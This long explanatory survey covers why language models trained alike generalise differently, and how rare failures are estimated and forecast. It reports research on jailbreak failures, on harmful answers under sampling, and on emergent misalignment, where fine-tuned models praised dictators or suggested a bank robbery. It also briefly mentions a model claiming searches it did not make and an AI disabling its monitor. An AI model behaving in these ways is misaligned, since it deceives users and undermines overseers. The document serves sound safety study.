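The loss fell throughout training, even while the runs' predictions were becoming less alike. This can happen when runs learn things in different orders. Suppose one model has learned what follows "Merry" and another has learned what follows "Happy New". Each predicts text better than before, but they now disagree after both phrases.

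By the end of training, the smallest models' predictions differed between runs about as much as at the start. On infrequent tokens, they differed more. Untrained networks agree because they all treat every token as about equally likely, but training had not led the runs to similar predictions for rare words. Runs agreed much better on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" than on nouns. The loss gives rare contexts little weight, so one would expect the data to constrain predictions least there.

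The sample was small and entirely English, but Fehlauer and colleagues saw the last two phases again in reruns of BERT, a different kind of model. The reruns came from *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), which released 25 of them, five with copies saved during training. Their purpose was to let researchers tell whether a finding about BERT holds for the training procedure or only for the single copy studied until then.

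### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Some differences between reruns arise because the runs learn the same ability at different times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could predict the next digit in a string that had begun to repeat. At the smaller sizes, some of the ten runs never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters all ten did, but at different points in training. In a typical run, the probability of the right digit stayed low for a long time, then jumped just as the network's attention began to focus on the relevant earlier digits. Copying the new attention patterns into a version saved before the jump gave that version most of the ability. Two runs can thus differ at the end of training only because one has made the jump and the other has not.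 More training or a larger network may remove such a difference.

Larger networks help less when the data fit two rules equally well. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" One rule that fits such examples moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English. Another moves whichever auxiliary comes first, so it would turn "My unicorn that can sing does move" into "Can my unicorn that sing does move?" The training questions all fit both rules, although other training sentences gave hints.

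Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks of each size. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. These larger networks applied a rule consistently, but which rule still depended on the random seed. Some networks learned the wrong rule even when every hint in the training data favoured the right one.

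In another experiment, using a larger model did make the runs more alike. Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, randomised its last layers 80 times, and trained each copy on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the others scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing. This split was not visible in their training losses, which formed a single smooth cluster. With 1.5 billion parameters, all 80 copies learned the format, which the training text had shown them.

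Differences can also stay hidden until developers train a model further. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned every model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using problems whose four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test problems mixed cities from both groups.

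The final pretraining losses lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%. Fifteen models reached 30%, and two of these were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as a random choice of 27 models would include. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

Yang and Park then tried to transfer the ability from a good model to two poor ones. When they trained the poor models to imitate the good model's internal activations, accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 27% and 28%. When they trained the poor models to imitate its output probabilities instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%, even though their outputs had become more like the good model's. This fits the earlier theory that models with the same outputs can respond differently to further training. The cities task is artificial, but copying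 activations from deep layers also helped in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

### Which prompts does a rerun refuse?

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get around this training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether reruns fail to refuse the same prompts. They started with 1-billion-parameter models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes, which used different corpora or different ways of filtering and mixing them. They then ran the same safety training twice from each model, with different seeds, which made 150 models.

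They collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 prompts, and a classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not. They then calculated how strongly two models' failure rates correlate across prompts, after correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failures |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 |
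| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The squared correlation between two models' results, which is the share of the variation in one set that the other explains, is 97% when the models share a pretraining run, 66% when they come from separate runs on the same data, and 61% when those runs use different data. Most of the agreement between separate runs therefore has a source other than a shared corpus, possibly the shared safety training and network design, or some prompts being harder for any model to refuse. Sharing a pretraining run increases agreement much more than sharing a recipe does, and this held for all 25 recipes.

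Training a model again with the same seed does not exactly reproduce its failures. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and text order. Graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding introduced tiny differences that grew during training. Failures in the original and the repeats had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same data. Sharing only the starting weights or only the text order had no detectable effect on the correlation.

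The classifier missed many refusals, which could have distorted the results. Chang and colleagues therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, and again found that models from the same pretraining run agreed more with each other. This pattern also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. However, all the models came from one family, and prompts designed to cause failures do not reliably show how much reruns differ on ordinary requests.

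### Errors that every run shares

If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half the rate at which they disagree. Similarly, if two models' distributions over continuations are a total variation distance of t apart, at least one of them is t/2 or more from the target distribution. Repeating the training can therefore prove that models make errors even on prompts for which nobody knows the target distribution.

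Models trained the same way can agree and still be wrong. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, pairs of models disagreed on 6.9% of the ordinary test examples. At least one model is wrong whenever two disagree, so the average error rate had to be at least 3.45%. The actual rate was about 16%. All 100 models mislabelled the same 526 examples, which account for about a third of a typical model's errors. Some of these examples arguably had wrong official labels, but others required counting or knowledge of the world that all the models lacked.

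Reruns also share any bias that comes from the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training photographs, so retraining would probably make the program rely on them again. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such structural failures from underspecification because the training data favour the wrong behaviour. Language models have the same problem when the source differs from the target, because every rerun trains on text from the same source.

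Changing the random seed also produces only some of the models that fit the data, so D'Amour and colleagues call reruns a conservative indicator. In the artificial language of Reizinger and colleagues, deliberate training produced behaviour well outside the range of the ordinary runs, with nearly the same loss. A few runs may also miss a rare outcome. If Yang and Park had trained ten models instead of 278, they would have had about a 57% chance of seeing none that reached 30%.

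Reruns share a network design, optimiser and tokenizer as well as training data. If they all continue an unfamiliar prompt in the same way, the reason may be the design, optimiser or tokenizer rather than the data, and a different training procedure might produce a different continuation from the same data.

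## How wrong can a model be on prompts far from its training data?

A low average error on the training distribution limits the average error in use, but the limit weakens as people's prompts become less like the training text. Let s(x) be the probability of a prompt x under the source distribution and d(x) its probability under the deployment distribution. Let e(x) be the model's excess loss on the next token after x, meaning the KL divergence between the right distribution and the model's. Then

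average error in deployment = Σ d(x) e(x) = Σ s(x) × [d(x)/s(x)] × e(x) ≤ R × Σ s(x) e(x)

where the sums run over all prompts and R is the largest value of d(x)/s(x). The last sum is the average error on the source. Since e(x) is never negative, replacing every ratio by the largest one can only increase the total. The argument assumes that a prompt has the same right continuations in both settings. If users want facts where the source contains fiction, the bound limits only the model's distance from the source.

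Suppose the average error on the source is 0.01 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so each bound on the loss also limits how far the probabilities can differ.

| Largest ratio R | Limit on average error | Limit on average total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 nats | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.1 nats | 0.22 |
| 200 | 2 nats | 1 |
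| 1 million | 10,000 nats | none |

With a ratio of 10, the probability that the model gives to any set of next tokens is off by at most 22 percentage points on average. No probability can be off by more than 100 percentage points, so Pinsker's inequality adds nothing once the ratio reaches 200. A limit of 10,000 nats is also uninformative, because even the earlier program that had learned nothing was off by at most 11.5 nats. If users send a prompt that has zero probability under the source, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

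The error can reach the limit if the model's mistakes all fall on the prompts that have become more common. This happened in the earlier example of a hidden difference, where the average error rose ten-million-fold.

The error can still be small when the bound is useless. A model that has learned the correct procedure for multiplication gets the right answer for numbers that never appear in the corpus, even though the ratio for those prompts is infinite. The bound shows only what a low average loss guarantees, whatever the model's inductive bias.

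The largest ratio can also be huge when a deployment is only mildly unusual. If each token of a 50-token prompt is 1.5 times as likely in deployment as in the source, the ratio for the whole prompt is about 600 million. A more careful calculation sometimes gives a much smaller figure. If legal questions make up 3% of the source and 30% of a law firm's prompts, but otherwise look the same in both, the ratio is 10, however long the questions are. If 99% of prompts have a ratio of at most 10, those prompts contribute at most 0.1 nats to the average error, even if nothing limits the error on the other 1%.

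### Improbable prompts magnify small errors

Conditioning on a prompt means dividing by its probability, so a negligible error can become large when the prompt is very unlikely.

Suppose ten of every 10 billion texts in the source begin with a certain headline about a medical breakthrough, and nine of those ten are genuine reports and one is a hoax. A model gives the genuine reports the right probability but gives the hoaxes a probability of nine in 10 billion instead of one. Over all texts, this is an error of eight parts in 10 billion. But once a user types the headline, the model's probability of a genuine report is 50% when it should be 90%. In general, conditioning on a prompt can multiply the total variation distance by as much as one divided by the prompt's probability.

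Some alignment researchers describe a prompt as applying bits of optimisation to a model's distribution. A prompt with a probability of one in two applies one bit, one in a thousand about ten, and one in a billion about thirty. Each bit halves the part of the distribution that remains and can double the error. On this view, asking a model to comment on a draft is safer than asking for a textbook written a century from now, after researchers have solved some hard problem. The textbook prompt selects a tiny part of the model's distribution, where small inaccuracies could dominate the result. Even a perfect predictor might produce a textbook that doesn't help in our future, because the prompt favours possible futures in which the problem turned out to be easy.

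Counting bits overstates how wrong models are likely to be on ordinary prompts, though. At 2 nats per token, any 50-token prompt contains about 144 bits, and models continue most such prompts well. Most of those bits come from names, wording and other details that hardly affect what makes a good continuation. The magnification matters when a prompt has to distinguish possibilities that the training text seldom distinguished, such as real and imagined breakthroughs.

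### When a model's output becomes its prompt

A model trains on text from the corpus, but when it generates text, its own output becomes part of the prompt. It can therefore start from a familiar prompt and end up with text unlike anything in its training data.

How much errors compound depends on whether the model recovers from its first mistake. Suppose a model makes one mistake per 10,000 tokens when the preceding text is correct, and writes responses of 1,000 tokens. If it recovers immediately each time, the average response contains 0.1 wrong tokens. If every token after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 48. In the second case, doubling the length of a short response roughly quadruples the number of wrong tokens, because it doubles both the chance of a mistake and the average amount of text after it.

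A small KL divergence over whole texts rules out frequent failures of this kind. Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to limit how much worse a model's own texts can score than source texts, for any score with a fixed range. If the divergence is 0.01 nats per text, the total variation distance is at most about 0.071. So if 0.1% of source texts degenerate into repetition, at most about 7.2% of the model's texts do. But if the divergence is 0.01 nats per token, the inequality gives no useful limit for a text of 1,000 tokens. The limit also assumes that the model's texts start the same way as source texts.

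Strange prompts can make a model keep writing until it reaches a length limit. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built prompts by converting random numbers into 40 tokens, whether or not the tokens made sense together. They counted how often a response reached the limit of 20,000 tokens. With one set of random prompts, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, reached it 0.4% of the time, while Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning reached it on all 200 prompts. Many responses repeated themselves almost without end. Some included remarks that the model was stuck or should ask for clarification, and then carried on.

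Loops may persist because they become good predictions. If a sentence has already appeared ten times in a row, the most likely continuation in human text may well be an eleventh repetition. These experiments do not separate the effect of the strange prompt from that of the model's own output, so they cannot show how much of the failure comes from compounding errors.

### A billion prompts a day

The worst case can arise in three ways. An ordinary user may happen to type a rare prompt on which the model fails, which becomes more likely as the model receives more prompts. Someone searching for a failure can find one no matter how rarely the prompt would occur naturally. The deployment distribution may also shift, for example when a company puts the model into a new product, making previously rare prompts routine.

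A model that rarely fails can still fail every day if it receives enough prompts. If it fails on one prompt in 100 million and receives a billion prompts a day, it fails ten times a day on average. A developer who tests it on a million prompts before release has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A model may also occasionally fail on a prompt that it seems to handle safely, because it chooses its tokens at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B,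 from the Allen Institute for AI, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Measuring rare failures by random testing is slow, because a failure with a probability of one in a million occurs about once in a million tests. Importance sampling needs fewer tests. The tester draws samples from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and weights each failure by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. If one sample in ten fails and each failing sample is 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million.

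Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on transformers with only one, two or four layers. They defined the rare event as a particular token being the model's most probable next token after a random prompt. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then allowed only about 65,000 runs of the model.

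Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it depends on finding prompts that cause the event. Wu and Hilton give the hypothetical example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code made by scrambling the input. No feasible search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that doesn't require finding prompts that cause the event. It splits the model's internal activations for each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then combines each first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

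Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that recombination tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Importance sampling often failed the opposite way, returning exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu replaced this step with a score that can handle zeros. Their own method was less biased than recombination and usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they would if missing a danger were much worse than raising a false alarm, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate.

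Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the responses of larger models. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the answers by their probability under the original. For a given request, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Like the density-ratio bound, the method breaks down where the supports differ, so the altered model must give some probability to everything the original could write. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

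Another approach reaches a rare event in stages. Eshra and colleagues used it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that outsiders can test only by sending prompts and reading responses.

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens.
2. They made random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that brought the response below 878 tokens, until they again had 1,000 prompts.
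3. They repeated this with the longest tenth of the new responses, which had at least 1,719 tokens, and then once more with a threshold of 8,118.
4. In the last group, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000.

This took 3,700 responses, whereas the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one response of that length. In four comparisons on open models, the average of five staged estimates matched the estimate from ordinary random testing to within its margin of error. Eshra and colleagues did not check the method on much rarer events.

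Their results also show that a failure rate depends on the distribution of prompts as well as the model. When they built prompts for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 using its own tokens, 54.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, compared with 0.9% when they used the tokens of a small Qwen model. Neither figure is an estimate of the rate with real users.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

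Developers can also extrapolate from prompts that almost cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no response in a test shows the behaviour, some prompts have a higher elicitation probability than others.

The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and fits a line to them. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the negative logarithm of the highest probability should fall by the same factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. In an invented example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one in a million probability of causing the behaviour, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The negative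 logarithm has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should cause the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and this rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of looking only at the highest values.

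Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than calculating the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in this distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

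### Replaying real conversations

A developer can estimate the rates of common failures from the prompts that users actually send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. Another model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers compared the misbehaviour rates in these responses with those in real use. OpenAI now uses such simulations alongside its other safety checks, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

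The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. For some types of forbidden content, OpenAI also had tests built from difficult past prompts. On those types, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the tests. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model.

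The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had searched for information, 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations. The real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the test system and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in users' prompts from one model to the next therefore caused only modest errors.

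Older prompts also remained useful, although the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones. These results give some reason to expect that a model's behaviour will stay recognisable as chat prompts gradually change. They provide little evidence about sudden changes, such as giving a model new tools, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying them to such changes. Simulations can also miss rare failures, because a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

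### When a low average error is enough

How much rare failures matter depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Some alignment researchers call a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the model's decisions, so that only its average performance over a long period matters. Suggesting the next word of an email is close to low-stakes. If users start writing about a new subject, the suggestions may be poor for a while, but the developer can collect the new text and train the model on it before the mistakes do much harm.

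In an idealised version of this setting, the total loss compared with a model that always acts as intended is at most of the order of

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions before the developer can retrain on new data, and T is the total number of decisions. The average loss per decision shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many decisions make it ten times smaller. This holds however the prompts change, because the model keeps learning from the ones it receives. The proof works for simple models whose loss has a single valley. Neural networks don't meet this condition, but supporters of the idea expect them to behave similarly.

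Retraining also restores the density-ratio bound. If a tenth of the new training text comes from the current deployment distribution, no prompt can be more than ten times as likely in deployment as in training. Until the prompts change again, the average loss in deployment is therefore at most ten times the average loss on the new mixture.

But retraining requires a reliable way to recognise bad output. Without one, harm can build up through thousands of small decisions. A setting is also not low-stakes if the model can do something irreversible before anyone corrects it, such as ordering a fatal dose of a drug or disabling the system that monitors it. The developer then has to keep the probability of even one failure very low, and a low average loss does not show that it is.

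Random testing also does little to solve this problem. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one prompt in a billion, a developer would need to test about three billion prompts without seeing a failure, and the result would apply only to prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts.

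## What decides the continuation when the data do not?

When several models fit the training data well, inductive bias determines which one training produces. The four main sources of this bias are the design of the network (its architecture), the starting values of the parameters, the rule for updating them (the optimiser), and the order of the data.

A toy program shows how each source can matter. It predicts the price of a basket of fruit by adding up a learned price for each item. Its only training example is a basket that contains an apple and a pear and costs 2 euros. A user then asks for the price of an apple.

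| Training procedure | Price of an apple |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with both prices starting at 0 | 1.00 |
| Gradient descent, with the apple starting at 1 and the pear at 0 | 1.50 |
| An optimiser that changes one price at a time, apple first, from 0 | 2.00 |
| An architecture with a single price for all fruit | 1.00 |

All four versions price the training basket correctly. With a second basket, a pear and a plum for 2 euros, the order of the baskets can change the learned prices. Suppose all prices start at 0 and training goes through the baskets once, fitting each one exactly by changing the prices of its two fruits by the same amount. An apple then ends up at 1 euro if its basket comes first and at 50 cents if it comes second.

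Changing the random seed changes how real language models behave on unfamiliar prompts. Chai and Xiong raised the test loss by changing only the order of repeated text. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the architecture usually matters more than the optimiser. They cite networks that generalise well when trained without the randomness of small batches, and others that generalise when trained without gradients. In their view, a good architecture lets so many of the possible parameter settings generalise that most optimisers will find one.

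### The preference for simple patterns

Every learner needs a bias. Suppose a program sees the first nine digits of each of the 1,024 possible strings of ten zeros and ones, and guesses the last digit. Every nine-digit beginning occurs twice, once with each ending, so any method of guessing is right exactly half the time. David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, known as a no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, every learner does equally well on unseen cases.

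Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems are very different from random draws from all possible problems. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A million zeros have a very short program, but a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. At most about one in 500,000 of all 1,000-bit strings has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. They prove that nobody can learn random data like this. For example, a program of 10,000 bits can beat guessing by only about 0.007 nats per label on a million random yes-or-no labels. Real data sets compress well, so a learner that prefers simple patterns has a chance of learning many of them.

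Neural networks do seem to prefer simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its formula, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 may have learned this preference from human text, since people like simple sequences. But GPT-2 networks with random parameters, which had not been trained on anything, also produced simple, repetitive strings far more often than expected by chance. The loops that language models fall into may therefore come partly from the architecture and not only from repetition in the corpus.

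Another experiment turned tables of data, on subjects such as flight delays, into images with one pixel per column. Networks designed for photographs learned to classify these images even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

The simplicity account can explain too much. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends on the programming language, so almost any behaviour can look simple after the fact. Testing the account requires choosing a measure of simplicity in advance. It would be strong evidence against the account if networks regularly failed to learn or extend a rule that is short in every reasonable language.

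### Which rule survives when another is broken?

In *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, Bau and Andreas (2021) tried to predict how a model continues a sentence after an unexpected word, such as the last word of "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". A model could continue from the last word alone, as a bigram model does, or ignore that word and continue from the rest of the sentence.

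The experiments used small networks trained on English, Finnish, Mandarin and artificial languages. In the artificial languages, a symbol could be added where it had zero probability. These languages were also designed to make both kinds of evidence equally informative, so any preference for one kind had to come from the network.

The networks combined the two predictions, roughly by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling. Suppose there are only two candidates for the next word, and one has a probability of 80% based on the last word and 10% based on the rest. Averaging would give it 45%, but multiplying gives it 31%, because multiplication favours words that are plausible under both predictions. Bau and Andreas could also shift the balance slightly. Replacing random words during training made the artificial-language models rely more on the whole sentence, while adding noise to the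 networks' internal memory made them rely more on the last word.

Reizinger and colleagues tested rule extrapolation by giving a model a prompt that already breaks one rule. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extends this test to six artificial languages with two rules each.

The transformer was compared with four other architectures. The LSTM is an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory, and the xLSTM is a recent extension of it. Mamba also carries a state forward, but keeps information selectively. The fourth, a linear model, could not learn the training strings. The table shows how often the others followed the unbroken rule.

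| Valid strings | Rule still possible | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| a's, then as many b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
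| Nested brackets and parentheses | Brackets pair and nest | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, nesting optional | Brackets pair | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |

These averages over five runs somewhat overstate accuracy, because Mészáros and colleagues took the highest accuracy that each run reached. The transformer did best or nearly best on the last four languages but worst on the first two, which linguists class as the simplest kind.

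Both of those languages require the model to track whether a number is odd or even. A program needs only one bit of memory for this, so it is hard to think of a shorter rule. But even on familiar prompts, the transformer produced an even number of a's in only 39% and 16% of cases, although its loss was almost the same as the LSTM's. The transformer therefore had trouble learning the rule, before it had to extend it to unfamiliar prompts. The results also varied greatly between runs.

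This counts against the idea that all networks are biased towards whatever has the shortest program. It leaves open a weaker claim, that each architecture is biased towards what is simple for it to compute. Other researchers measure simplicity by program length in RASP-L, a small programming language they designed so that its operations match those of a transformer. Goldblum and colleagues accept a similar limit, that some short algorithms are beyond a transformer because it does a bounded amount of computation on each input.

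The order in which a transformer learned two rules fits the simplicity account better. Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probabilities of all eight-letter strings while the model trained on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The model first gave higher probability to all strings with the a's before the b's, and only later to just those with equal numbers of each. Mészáros and colleagues argue that the rule about order is simpler.

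### A standard for impossible prompts

These experiments treat following the remaining rule as the sensible response, but the reason is not obvious. Mészáros and colleagues therefore propose a standard for what an ideal reasoner would do, which they adapt from a method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

1. List every explanation that a computer could run. Each one must give next-token probabilities after every possible prompt, including prompts that it would never produce itself.
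2. Give each explanation a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest program.
3. Multiply the weight by the probability that the explanation gives to the training texts, and rescale so that the weights sum to one.
4. For a new prompt, average the explanations' predictions using these weights.

In symbols,

p(next token | prompt, D) = Σ wᵢ(D) × pᵢ(next token | prompt), with wᵢ(D) proportional to 2^(−Kᵢ) × pᵢ(D)

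where D is the training data and pᵢ is the i-th explanation.

In the language of a's followed by as many b's, no valid string starts with b. Suppose one explanation always balances the letters and is 100 bits long. Another does the same unless the prompt starts with b, when it stops at once. This extra condition makes it 110 bits long. Both give every training text the same probability, so the data cannot distinguish them. But the shorter one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the ideal reasoner will almost certainly balance the letters even when the prompt starts with b.

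In Solomonoff's original method, enough data will eventually outweigh the starting weights. Here no amount of data will, because no valid text starts with b. The choice of programming language therefore has a lasting effect as well. Translating the explanations into another language could make the second one shorter than the first, and more training data would not correct the result. The standard thus makes the continuation of an impossible prompt depend on which explanations are simple, a question it does not fully answer. It is also uncomputable, so Mészáros and colleagues offer it as a guide for judging models, not as a method for building them.

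### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning raises the same problem on a smaller scale. A data set on one subject is consistent with a narrow rule about that subject and with many broader rules, all of which give the same loss on the data.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for dictators. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites malicious answer rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the team had registered in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

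The controls show that insecure code alone does not explain the effect. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the requests asked for it as teaching material. An honest assistant would give the same answers to those requests.

Other groups have reproduced the main result. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared the effects of training on secure and insecure code in four models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) replaced code with advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. For each subject they wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions. Every set of wrong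 answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

The control with teaching material is less reliable in smaller models. Nadaf repeated the comparison in Qwen2.5-14B and found misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after insecure code and in 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version, the reverse of the expected order. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is sensitive to superficial properties of the data. A difference in response length explained most of the apparent, almost immediate recovery of a misaligned model after a few good examples.

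A model can behave well on most prompts while keeping the broader rule for others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then passed the standard tests almost perfectly. It still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the test added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the earlier training data and which the good examples had not covered.

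Harmless training data can have broad effects. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. They called this weird generalisation. The data fit both a narrow rule, to use old names for birds, and a broad one, to write like someone from that period.

These effects are hard to foresee. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, collected 6,575 data sets that read like ordinary training examples but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. They showed machine learning researchers 64 of the data sets and asked them to pick out a behaviour each one causes. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ye and colleagues also cite Anthropic's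 finding that a data set on business skills made Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, less honest.

### Why does the broad rule win?

The leading explanation is that the broad rule is easier for a pretrained network to adopt. Wang and colleagues looked for this rule inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

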